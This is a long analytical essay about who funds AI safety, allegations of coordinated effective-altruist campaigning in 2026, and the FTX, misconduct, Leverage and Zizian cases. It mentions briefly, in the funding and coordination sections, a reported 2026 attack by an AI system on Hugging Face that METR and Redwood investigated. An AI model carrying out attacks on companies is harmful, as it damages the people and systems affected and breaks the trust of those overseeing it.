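In their 2021 paper, Cremer and Kemp complained that people in the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous technology. That complaint is now out of date, because safety groups campaign for a slowdown. Nationalists accuse these groups of imposing a slowdown on the public, though the public may support one. In a poll described in a report quoted by thezvi, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

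### Fear of funders

When the paper came out, Cremer said it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Senior scholars had told her and Kemp privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified and did not say that any funder had made a threat.

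Her account is therefore weak evidence about funders but better evidence about the people who depend on them. If one donor provides most of a field's money, researchers may withhold criticism that the donor would have welcomed.

MacAskill replied that he was sorry to hear what had happened and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Others denied that any single approach dominated the field. Defenders can also argue that a donor who believes in bed nets need not fund researchers who think bed nets do harm. This argument is fair when researchers can find funding elsewhere, but less fair when there are few other donors. The paper did find a publisher, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished it as a book chapter.

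Cremer responded to the offer of money with a list, *EA Structural Reforms*. She wanted the movement's institutions to protect whistleblowers, name their funders and halve their reliance on effective altruist money within five years. She also wanted groups, possibly including randomly chosen members, to take over funding decisions in the same period, after experiments with small sums. She was less sure about a separate foundation to fund investigations of the movement, but thought it worth studying. Cremer says that MacAskill and his team did not follow up on the list.

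The collapse of FTX revived some of these ideas. *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, a post on the movement's forum, called many of them "obviously worth doing" but said that democratic funding was more complicated. In January 2023 a group of members anonymously proposed similar reforms in a long essay, "Doing EA Better".

Some effective altruists object that voters would never support the best grants. A cause is neglected because most people don't give to it, and a risky project may look foolish until it succeeds. This is a good argument against voting on every grant, but it doesn't apply to another of Cremer's proposals, in which randomly chosen members would review a funding committee's decisions.

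### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, now needs fewer people to make a grant decision. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grants says a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. One grant of $10 million went through 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving wants to move quickly because it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years.

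It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety research, security and training new people, up from $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Cremer and Kemp calculated that it had given a total of $196 million for AI risks by December 2021.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum post, estimates what the main funders give. The shares below come from adding up its figures.

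| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Share | Given in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 56% | $400 million | 72% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 20% | $60 million | 11% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 14% | $0 | 0% |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 6% | $30 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | $30 million | 2% | $35 million | 6% |
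| Others | $50 million | 3% | $29 million | 5% |

Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own figure, probably because the bulletin's covers more kinds of work. The list leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Even so, one couple seems to have supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025.

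These donors' share of funding is falling, but much of the new money comes from AI itself. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a possible further $40 billion a year that depends on two companies' stock market listings. Researchers who study whether AI is dangerous may soon rely mainly on people who got rich from it. The companies' joint giving is still small. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared just over $5 million from a fund run by an industry body.

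Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of funding one another instead of distant strangers. Coefficient Giving's grants to AI safety groups have grown about sixfold in two years, but its one-off increase for GiveWell's charities in 2026 was nearly as large. Jacobin's case will be stronger if the AI safety grants keep growing.

Anyone can look up many of the grants in Manifund's *Trace*, a database built from public sources, but Coefficient Giving does not publish all of its grants.

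### Paid advisers in Congress

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In December he reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

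Politico's series documented grants and jobs. Critics it quoted went further and concluded that the fellows were steering Congress towards distant dangers and rules that suited the leading AI companies. Horizon denied promoting any policy. A fellow who drafts a bill can influence it, but elected members have to pass it, and three years later Congress had still not passed a law requiring licences for advanced AI.

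Politico also reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Legislators who can't afford their own experts will get them from whoever is willing to pay. Congress used to have its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

### Following the money in 2026

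After Coxon's resignation, the commentator Kevin Bass posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) claims that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and is the main funder of a network that includes METR. He infers that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and cannot assess the company honestly.

If Bass is right about the stock, it is a serious conflict of interest, and groups that rely on Good Ventures should disclose it whenever they assess Anthropic or a competitor, since a report that embarrasses OpenAI, for example, could help Anthropic. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI in August, is getting more than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving.

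Bass's conclusion about METR goes too far. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from many donors, and it says AI companies do not pay it for evaluations. A slowdown would also probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, so safety groups that campaign for one are risking their own income. Bass essentially replies that alarm raises the shares' value by making Anthropic's models look powerful, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

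DataRepublican, a right-wing activist who analyses the finances of nonprofits, credited Bass with tracing the money and announced a map of the effective altruism network in September. The essay that introduced the map argues that effective altruists want to control both AI development and AI safety, and that their real aim is power. Grant records can show who paid whom, but they are weak evidence of motives. For motives, DataRepublican relies on an expected-value argument that any chance of extinction above zero justifies almost any act. Leading longtermists reject that conclusion, although Torres's critique shows that some of their calculations make it easy to reach.

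### The Stanford Review's investigation

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case in October. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown, based on how quickly events followed one another after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Two members of Congress introduced AI bills within two days. The employees' letter, the report by METR and Redwood on 26 August, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay followed.

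The Review links the people behind these events through grants, former jobs, political donations, marriages and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. For example, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the employees' letter. The Review links Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruist organisations, and Encode to donors including Tallinn's fund.

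Some of these links hold up. The Review says that Paul Christiano, who founded METR's parent organisation, once lived with Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed this itself in 2017, when it explained that both men advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky. Other claims are wrong or misleading:

| The Review's claim | What it gets wrong or omits |
|---|---|
| Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute | He is one of several founders. Two of the others, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, run it. |
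| Hedley is linked to FTX money because he worked at Longview in 2024–2025 | FTX went bankrupt in 2022, so the money came well before he did. |
| Adler came from the Roots of Progress Institute | He had spent about four years at OpenAI. The institute promotes technological progress. |
| Anthropic donated to two congressmen | Companies cannot give to federal candidates. Such totals combine gifts from employees and political committees. |

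The Review also describes Tallinn as the leader of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He supplies the money, but twelve evaluators took part in recommending grants in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

The omission about Adler matters most. Hedley had also worked for OpenAI, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Former employees who worry about the company have an obvious reason to help current employees write a letter, whether or not they have ties to effective altruism.

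### Do shared donors show coordination?

When one donor dominates a field, most groups in it will have a donor in common. Suppose 70 per cent of AI safety groups have money from Coefficient Giving, and someone picks five groups at random. The chance that at least two of them share that donor is:

1 − 0.3⁵ − (5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴) ≈ 0.97

Even if only 40 per cent of the groups had its money, the chance would be about 66 per cent. An investigator who looks for shared donors will therefore nearly always find them, whether or not there is a plan. The same is true of forum accounts, which anyone can open.

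The order of events is also weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. People who have worried about AI for years would probably write letters, bills and reports within weeks of an AI system attacking a company, whether or not they were coordinating. The attack, which came first, counts against a plan because the people the Review accuses did not cause it. OpenAI itself let METR and Redwood investigate, and limited what they could examine.

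thezvi thinks the news changed minds directly. He quotes Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention but found at least six members of Congress coming through a meeting he had arranged with one. That account comes from a campaigner, but it fits the polls, which show concern rising quickly in the same weeks.

Some people did coordinate. The employees' letter named the two nonprofits that had helped with it. According to the Review, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people, including Encode's general counsel, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly told the newspaper in advance, and he or someone else had probably told a few allies.

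Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, concludes that Coxon had long believed in AI doom and chose his moment with the help of an organised network, though he grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI, so he has a stake in the argument. He may be right that the announcement was planned, but people who leave a company to warn the public often speak to a journalist first, and planning doesn't show that a donor asked for the announcement or that it was part of a larger scheme.

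The Review's method can also be applied to the Review itself. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper in 1987. David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale are both former editors, and Lonsdale backs a political group that opposes strict AI rules. Thiel and Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, whose chief technology officer attacked effective altruists on the day Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Ten days later, a memo against the movement was circulating in the White House, and the Review's article followed in October. These connections and their timing are much more likely to reflect people with similar opinions knowing each other and reading the same news than all of them following a plan.

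Messages would be better evidence than timelines. The Review would have been right if the organisers of the letter, the investigation and the resignation had agreed on the timing beforehand, or if a donor had made grants conditional on taking part.

### Money on the other side

In elections, opponents of strict AI rules started with far more money. Leading the Future, the group that Lonsdale backs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its largest backers were Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections, which brought the opponents' total to about $190 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI rules. Public First Action was also raising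 money elsewhere, however, and most of the campaign was still to come.

Large companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, across all subjects. OpenAI reported about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million.

These sums don't show who has more influence. American charities can't legally campaign for candidates, so safety donors give mainly to research, training and advocacy. A fellowship or a report may shape what legislators consider reasonable years before they vote, but a legislator who fears a $10 million advertising campaign may ignore the report. An objection to private money in AI policy applies to both kinds, and Anthropic's $20 million is corporate money too, like Meta's.

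### What would prove undue influence

In the 1960s, the American sugar industry's research foundation paid Harvard scientists to write a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease. The foundation set the review's aim and read drafts, but the scientists did not disclose its involvement when they published the review in 1967. Researchers showed this in 2016 by publishing letters between the foundation and the scientists.

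Comparable evidence against AI safety donors might include a contract that let a donor block publication, a draft whose conclusions changed after the donor complained, or emails in which a donor secretly directed a campaign for a bill. None of the investigations above found anything like this.

Some published results count against the suspicion that donors steer research. The Review says the Forecasting Research Institute gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, yet the institute published the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction. Coefficient Giving also published Thorstad's sceptical review. In 2025 METR reported that AI tools had made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, a result that would not help anyone trying to make AI look powerful.

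But a donor can shape a field by choosing whom to fund, without pressing anyone to change a result and so without leaving written evidence of pressure. If Coefficient Giving mostly funds people who already think AI may kill everyone, they may all report their findings honestly, but few people will be looking for reasons to doubt those findings.

Coefficient Giving could remove the names from a sample of past applications, ask outside reviewers to grade them, and check whether sceptical proposals fared worse than equally good ones from people who share its fears about AI. To find out whether its grants change what researchers work on and conclude, it could draw lots among proposals close to its cut-off and compare the winners with the losers a few years later. Neither test would cover sceptics who never applied, but the foundation Cremer suggested could pay some of them to look for flaws in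 the case for AI risk. One per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026 would give that foundation $10 million a year.

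## Fraud, abuse and violence in and around the communities

For most of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried looked likely to become a larger donor than anyone who now funds AI safety, but much of the money belonged to his customers. His fraud is the best documented case that critics cite when they say these movements harm people, because a jury heard the evidence. Critics also cite accusations of sexual misconduct among effective altruists, the distress of former members of the group Leverage Research, and six deaths linked to the so-called Zizians.

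Critics who blame the ideas think that people who maximise expected value without limits will eventually lie, steal or worse. Others blame the way some groups live, because their members are cut off from outsiders, are convinced that the world depends on them, and have the same people as bosses, housemates and lovers. Defenders usually answer that the culprits would have done harm anywhere. These explanations can be combined, but they predict different things. If the ideas are to blame, other people who hold them should behave in similar ways, while if the living arrangements are to blame, there should be similar harm in groups that live this way but have quite different beliefs.

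### FTX

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill met him in 2012 and told him about earning to give. He became a trader, gave away much of his pay and worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre. Many of Alameda's first employees and lenders came from the movement. He opened the FTX exchange in 2019, and in February 2022 he launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Nick Beckstead ran the fund and MacAskill advised it.

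FTX secretly let Alameda spend FTX customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan also found that he had lied on the witness stand. Bankman-Fried, who had pleaded not guilty, appealed.

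Bankman-Fried had been open about his attitude to risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would take a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. He said he would, with some caveats, and that he would keep playing double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 22 per cent higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840.

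Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in his utilitarianism and that only the total good mattered. This is better evidence for blaming the ideas than critics usually have, because he had described his view of risk before FTX collapsed and a close colleague described his ethics under oath. However, Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence.

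However, days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said he had meant something narrower. Kaplan concluded that Bankman-Fried knew he was committing crimes and had made a bad bet about getting caught, but someone who simply wanted to be rich and powerful could have made the same bet.

Mac Aulay and about half of Alameda's staff left in 2018 after disputes over Bankman-Fried's honesty and handling of risk. Many of them were effective altruists who shared his moral views. But Ellison and the engineer Nishad Singh, who both stayed and pleaded guilty, were effective altruists too. Large frauds also happened at cryptocurrency companies with no known link to the movement. Alex Mashinsky of Celsius got 12 years in prison, and Do Kwon of Terraform Labs got 15.

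Effective altruist ideas probably made Bankman-Fried more willing to take enormous risks. A man who wants money for himself would gain little from a second ten billion dollars, so he should not bet the first ten billion on a coin toss. Bankman-Fried argued that a donor is different, because the second ten billion could save almost as many lives as the first. That is reasonable when a donor bets his own money and nobody else suffers if he loses. Neither condition held at FTX, and the movement's leaders had praised the reasoning more often than they had mentioned the conditions.

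Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had also warned several of those leaders, including MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, in 2018 and 2019 that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, refused ordinary business controls and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Nobody has shown that they knew of the later theft. But when Elon Musk asked MacAskill in a March 2022 text message whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!", according to court documents from another case. That was a poor answer after such warnings, even if MacAskill thought they came from one side of a business quarrel.

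Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate also sold FTX's shares in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion. This helped it promise most customers more than their accounts were worth on the day of the bankruptcy, though many would have had more if they had kept their coins. Kaplan rejected the recovery as an excuse and compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles with stolen money and wins.

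A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Britain's Charity Commission opened an inquiry in January 2023 and later closed it without finding unlawful conduct. Effective Ventures replaced trustees and began to turn its projects into separate organisations with their own boards. But it published only a short summary of the law firm's findings, and nobody carried out a full public inquiry into why the warnings had so little effect. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the American charity's board over its handling of the crisis, called for one in 2024.

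### Sexual misconduct

In February 2023 Time published an investigation by Charlotte Alter, who had interviewed more than 30 people in and around effective altruism. Seven women described experiences ranging from harassment to coercion and assault. One recalled that an influential man had flown her to Britain for a job interview and expected her to stay in his home, where he made a sexual remark to her. Several women thought older men had used their position, or the community's enthusiasm for polyamory, to pressure them.

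This evidence is testimony, and most of the men were anonymous, so readers could not check the accounts. One account was confirmed when a trustee of the British charity publicly identified himself as the man in the story about the interview, apologised and resigned. The Centre for Effective Altruism staff member who handled complaints also apologised for not doing enough about his behaviour, which she had known about since 2021.

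Other members complained that the article mixed effective altruists with people from the wider Bay Area technology scene, and said that organisers had already banned some of the men from events. They also objected to its treatment of polyamory. A ban suggests that organisers took a complaint seriously, but it doesn't protect a woman who meets the same man at a house party. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, one of the few women who spoke under her own name, had posted about her experiences on the movement's forum and received a good deal of hostility.

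The way members live and work explains sexual misconduct in these communities better than their ideas do. In a small field, a man can be a woman's landlord, her friend's partner and an adviser to the fund that pays her. Universities and start-ups with none of these beliefs have similar problems when supervisors sleep with people whose careers they control. The case for donating bed nets doesn't justify propositioning a job applicant, but the communities' ideas may have made it harder to complain. A woman who believes that a man's work could save thousands of lives may hesitate to damage his career, and so may the person who receives her complaint.

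### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded the nonprofit Leverage Research in 2011. Its members hoped to improve the world through a new theory of the mind. It organised early conferences for effective altruists, but few people in the wider movement accepted its theory. Most of the original group dissolved in 2019.

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published an account of her time there. She described people who lived together, believed that they might be the world's best hope, and examined one another's minds in long sessions. The person asking a member about her deepest fears might also be her boss. Some members came to believe that people could pass harmful mental "objects" to each other, and talked of demons. Curzi said she needed a long time to recover, and that the group had discouraged members from speaking about it.

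Anders apologised for the harm that she and others had suffered. Leverage then held its own inquiry, which concluded that a few members had had very bad experiences and many others had valued their time there. Another former member, who wrote as Cathleen, defended the project at length while admitting serious mistakes. These accounts don't contradict one another much, because the same arrangement can suit most members and badly hurt a few. But no court has examined any of this, and an organisation that investigates itself has a motive to emphasise the majority's experience.

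Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, compares Leverage with the Zizians and other groups in a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs and considers some of the groups harmless. Brennan talked to people who had been in several of them.

Brennan thinks the community's founding texts attract people who hope that better thinking will make them heroes. When newcomers discover that nobody can teach them this, some follow a confident person who says he can. Rationalists also pride themselves on acting on their conclusions, so they may change how they live because of a bizarre argument that a student elsewhere would discuss and forget. But Brennan puts much of the blame on isolation and on long hours analysing one another's psychology. A group that builds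 software finds out it is wrong when the program fails, but a group that looks for hidden damage in its members' minds can always find more. Brennan therefore advises people to keep friends outside the group, separate their work from their home life and distrust arguments that tell them to ignore ordinary morality.

This explanation seems about right for Leverage. Its members did not need expected-value calculations to hurt one another, and religious communes and therapy groups have collapsed in much the same way. But the belief that the world was at stake mattered, because it gave members a reason to accept conditions they would have refused in an ordinary job.

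### The Zizians

Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, is a transgender woman who moved to the Bay Area around 2016 and took an interest in AI safety. She fell out with the rationalists' institutions but kept a small following. Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes the group as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. Outsiders gave the group the name "Zizians".

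The group broke with the wider community years before the killings. According to VTDigger, police arrested LaSota, Emma Borhanian, a member called Leatham and another friend in November 2019 while the four were protesting at a rationalist group's event in Sonoma County.

By 2022 Borhanian, Leatham and another member, Dao, were living in converted box trucks on a rented lot in Vallejo, California, and faced eviction. Prosecutors say the three attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind. Courthouse News reports that the attack shattered part of his skull and left a samurai sword through his body. Lind shot Borhanian dead and wounded Leatham. Lind was due to testify at the survivors' trial but was killed in January 2025, three days before a border agent and another member of the group died in a shooting in Vermont.

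| Who died | Where and when | Charges and state of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member | Vallejo, November 2022 | Dao and Leatham face charges of murder, for provoking the fatal shot, and of attempted murder. Awaiting trial in February 2026. |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle, a member, in June 2026. She denies killing them. |
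| Curtis Lind | Vallejo, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge. Awaiting trial in February 2026. |
| David Maland, a border agent | Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. |
| Felix Bauckholt, a member | The same shooting | A border agent fired the fatal shot, according to the authorities. |

By February 2026, seven members were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Some defendants have contributed to the delays. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025), based on nearly 1,000 pages of court records, describes Leatham's frequent disruptions and attempts to disqualify judges. She called one hearing a "show trial".

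The evidence against Michelle Zajko, who is charged with killing her parents, is circumstantial. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney, Tanner Rouse: "We don't have a smoking gun." A neighbour's camera recorded two people arriving at her parents' house, one of whom said "Mom", and Zajko was the couple's only child. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) adds that shell casings at the scene matched a gun that someone had fired at Zajko's home in Vermont, though police have never found the gun. Investigators say they also have a list she made of mistakes in the killings, such as leaving the casings behind. The list is damning if genuine, but no jury has seen it, and Rouse says he does not know who was with her. Zajko wrote "I didn't murder my parents" in an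 open letter quoted in Law&Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down*.

Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the Vermont shooting. *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) quotes a filing that questions the accuracy and candour of the officers' statements. In September, at the first hearing in more than a year, the judge complained that prosecutors and defence lawyers were exchanging evidence too slowly. She set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

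Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any killing. She denies a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive, and Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reports that she will represent herself. A separate Maryland case against LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, over guns, drugs and trespassing was due to go to trial in February. Ngo, in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a hostile article on a partisan site, says that Maryland suspended its case against LaSota in August.

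The Zizians took some ideas from the rationalists. LaSota's blog drew on a theory, popular on LessWrong, that someone who never gives in to threats, whatever the consequences, gives other people no reason to make them. A person who saw an eviction as such a threat might fight when almost anyone else would move out. This is a plausible motive for the attack on Lind, but it is speculation until a trial produces evidence. Thousands of other people have read about the theory without attacking their landlords.

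The group's isolation looks at least as important. Members lived in trucks, broke with their families and later hid from the police, so few people could talk them out of anything. Their estrangement from other rationalists partly clears the community of responsibility, since it had neither directed nor sheltered them. But several of them had met through it, and when a community shuts out a troubled group, the members are left with only one another. It is hard to judge how dangerous they would have been elsewhere, because the court records show too little about their earlier lives.

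### The base-rate problem

A list of bad cases can't show that a community is worse than others. That requires knowing its base rate, meaning how often such cases occur among its members in a given period, and the rate in comparable communities. Critics seldom give either rate, and defenders who say that every movement has a few criminals don't give them either.

Whether the killings exceed the number expected from the national homicide rate depends on who counts as part of the community. The United States has roughly six homicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, a community of 10,000 would commit about two homicides in three years, and one of 100,000 about 18. Prosecutors accuse Zizians of killing four people between the end of 2022 and January 2025. That is more than expected if the community consists of 10,000 committed members, and far fewer if it includes 100,000 regular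 readers of rationalist blogs. Educated people commit fewer homicides than average, which makes the comparison less favourable to the community. But all four deaths involve one tiny group, so they are weak evidence about anyone else, and someone who considers the Zizians outsiders by 2022 would count none.

Reports differ on the number of deaths. Most count six, including two members shot dead by other people, while Ngo says eight without listing them.

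The seven women's accounts in Time raise a similar difficulty. Suppose effective altruism has 3,000 women, and 2 per cent of them experience harassment or assault within it each year. That makes 300 cases in five years. A journalist who looks hard might find seven of them, but she might also find seven if there had been only 30 cases, or 1,000. Harassment is common enough almost everywhere that seven accounts would be unsurprising in a movement of this size. The accounts may still be reason enough to change how the movement handles complaints, since a woman's complaint deserves a proper response whether or not harassment is more common in her community than elsewhere.

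The rate of fraud is even harder to estimate because the relevant groups are so small. In 2022 effective altruism had two donors who seemed able to give billions, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, and Bankman-Fried committed fraud. A sample of two doesn't show how common fraud is among such donors. It would be fairer to compare founders of large cryptocurrency companies who had ties to effective altruism with those who didn't, but there are too few of them for a useful answer.

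Sexual misconduct is the easiest of these subjects to study. In 2019 the Association of American Universities surveyed students at 33 universities, and about 26 per cent of undergraduate women reported that, since enrolling, they had experienced sexual contact by force or when they could not consent. The survey asked about specific acts, so the answers depended less on what each student meant by "assault". Researchers could put the same questions to effective altruists and rationalists, and to people of similar age in graduate schools, start-ups and political campaigns. They would have to include people who had left the communities, because those with the worst experiences are probably the least likely to answer a community survey.

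The closest thing to an estimate of how common sexual harassment is in the rationalist community is a survey Scott Alexander ran of his own readers in 2018. Readers in computing and other technical fields reported less sexual harassment at work than those in most other fields. But the survey only compared his readers' fields with one another, and few of the respondents were women. It also asked about harassment at work, while most harassment of the kind Time described happens at parties, in shared houses or between people at different organisations. The results are a reason to doubt that technical people are unusually likely to harass others, but they do not give a rate for the rationalist community.

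To study groups like Leverage, a researcher could list all the shared houses and small projects that rationalists started between, say, 2010 and 2020, and find out how each one ended. Brennan's half a dozen would be alarming out of 20 such groups but much less so out of 500. The researcher could also record which groups combined work with home life or discouraged outside friendships, and compare them with religious and political groups that did the same. If isolated groups fail equally often whatever they believe, communities should worry more about living arrangements than about doctrine. If the rationalist ones fail more often even with similar arrangements, the critics who blame the ideas would have a much stronger case.

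## How critics use quotations, labels and comparisons

Hardly anyone has data on how common fraud and abuse are in these communities, so critics more often argue from what members have written. They repeatedly quote the same few passages, which anyone can check against the original works.

### Bostrom's "mere ripples"

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) lists disasters humanity has survived, including Chernobyl, AIDS and both world wars. He calls them tragic for the people immediately affected, but writes that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres put the phrase in the title of a 2021 critique of longtermism and pointed out that the disasters it describes include the Holocaust. Critics infer that longtermists think such horrors hardly matter.

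The phrase comes from an argument that people have learned to handle epidemics and wars better by surviving them and trying something else next time, but cannot learn from extinction this way. Bostrom plainly did not regard the Holocaust as trivial. Earlier in the paper he says that calling a disaster "endurable" doesn't make it acceptable, and he describes a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as extremely horrible.

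But Bostrom also says that these disasters haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, which was about 3 per cent of everyone alive at the time but less than 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived. The second comparison is presumably the one he had in mind. By that standard, almost no event in history is significant. Critics can fairly infer that Bostrom ranks any disaster humanity survives far below one it doesn't, since he wants reducing existential risk to be "a dominant consideration" for anyone concerned with humankind as a whole.

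A less famous part of the paper is much better evidence of what longtermist reasoning might permit than an unfortunate metaphor. In *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, a Current Affairs interview with the magazine's editor, Nathan Robinson, Torres correctly says that Bostrom has argued that pre-emptive violence might be necessary. In the paper, Bostrom imagines that hostile groups will soon be able to build tiny self-copying robots that could destroy the biosphere. If a country that has attacked nobody refuses to accept controls and persuasion fails, he thinks other countries have a duty to use force against it. He wants them to use no more force than necessary and perhaps to compensate the country's people.

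### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". He reasoned that people in rich countries produce and invent more, so saving one of them does more for later generations. He finished the thesis almost a decade before he ran Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

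In the Current Affairs interview, Torres presents Beckstead's conclusion as a rule that longtermists should prioritise saving lives in rich countries, and leaves out the qualifier that other things must be equal. The qualifier matters a great deal because other things are far from equal. GiveWell estimates that malaria medicine saves a life for about $4,000. If an American hospital could save one for $400,000, a donor would have to consider the American life 100 times as important to choose the hospital, and Beckstead suggests no such figure. Torres accepts that some longtermists give money to relieve poverty.

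The qualifier doesn't answer the moral objection, though. If a lifeguard could reach only one of two drowning children, one from Denmark and one from Chad, other things really would be equal, and Beckstead's reasoning would favour the Danish child. Someone who finds that ranking repugnant has understood it correctly, although Beckstead could answer that his thesis deals only with what has the best consequences and leaves aside justice and special obligations. He also says that he doesn't have great confidence in its main claim.

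The reasoning also depends on an unreliable forecast. In the year 1000, it would have favoured a child in Baghdad over one in London, and nobody then could have known where the Industrial Revolution would begin.

### Yudkowsky's air strikes

In March 2023, a week after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky replied in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called on governments to shut down every large training run and track all specialised chips sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large computer cluster, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of one.

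Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is a roughly fair statement of Eliezer Yudkowsky's priorities, but it omits that he proposed to risk a nuclear war, not to start one. His article was a policy proposal addressed to governments, so critics are right to take it literally but would be wrong to read it as a call for private violence.

Sympathetic readers have made Yudkowsky's proposal sound milder. A later profile in TIME describes strikes "in the case of violations". Under a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter summarized it as "international treaties with teeth", and another objected that Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed. The objection is correct, since a country can't violate an agreement it never joined.

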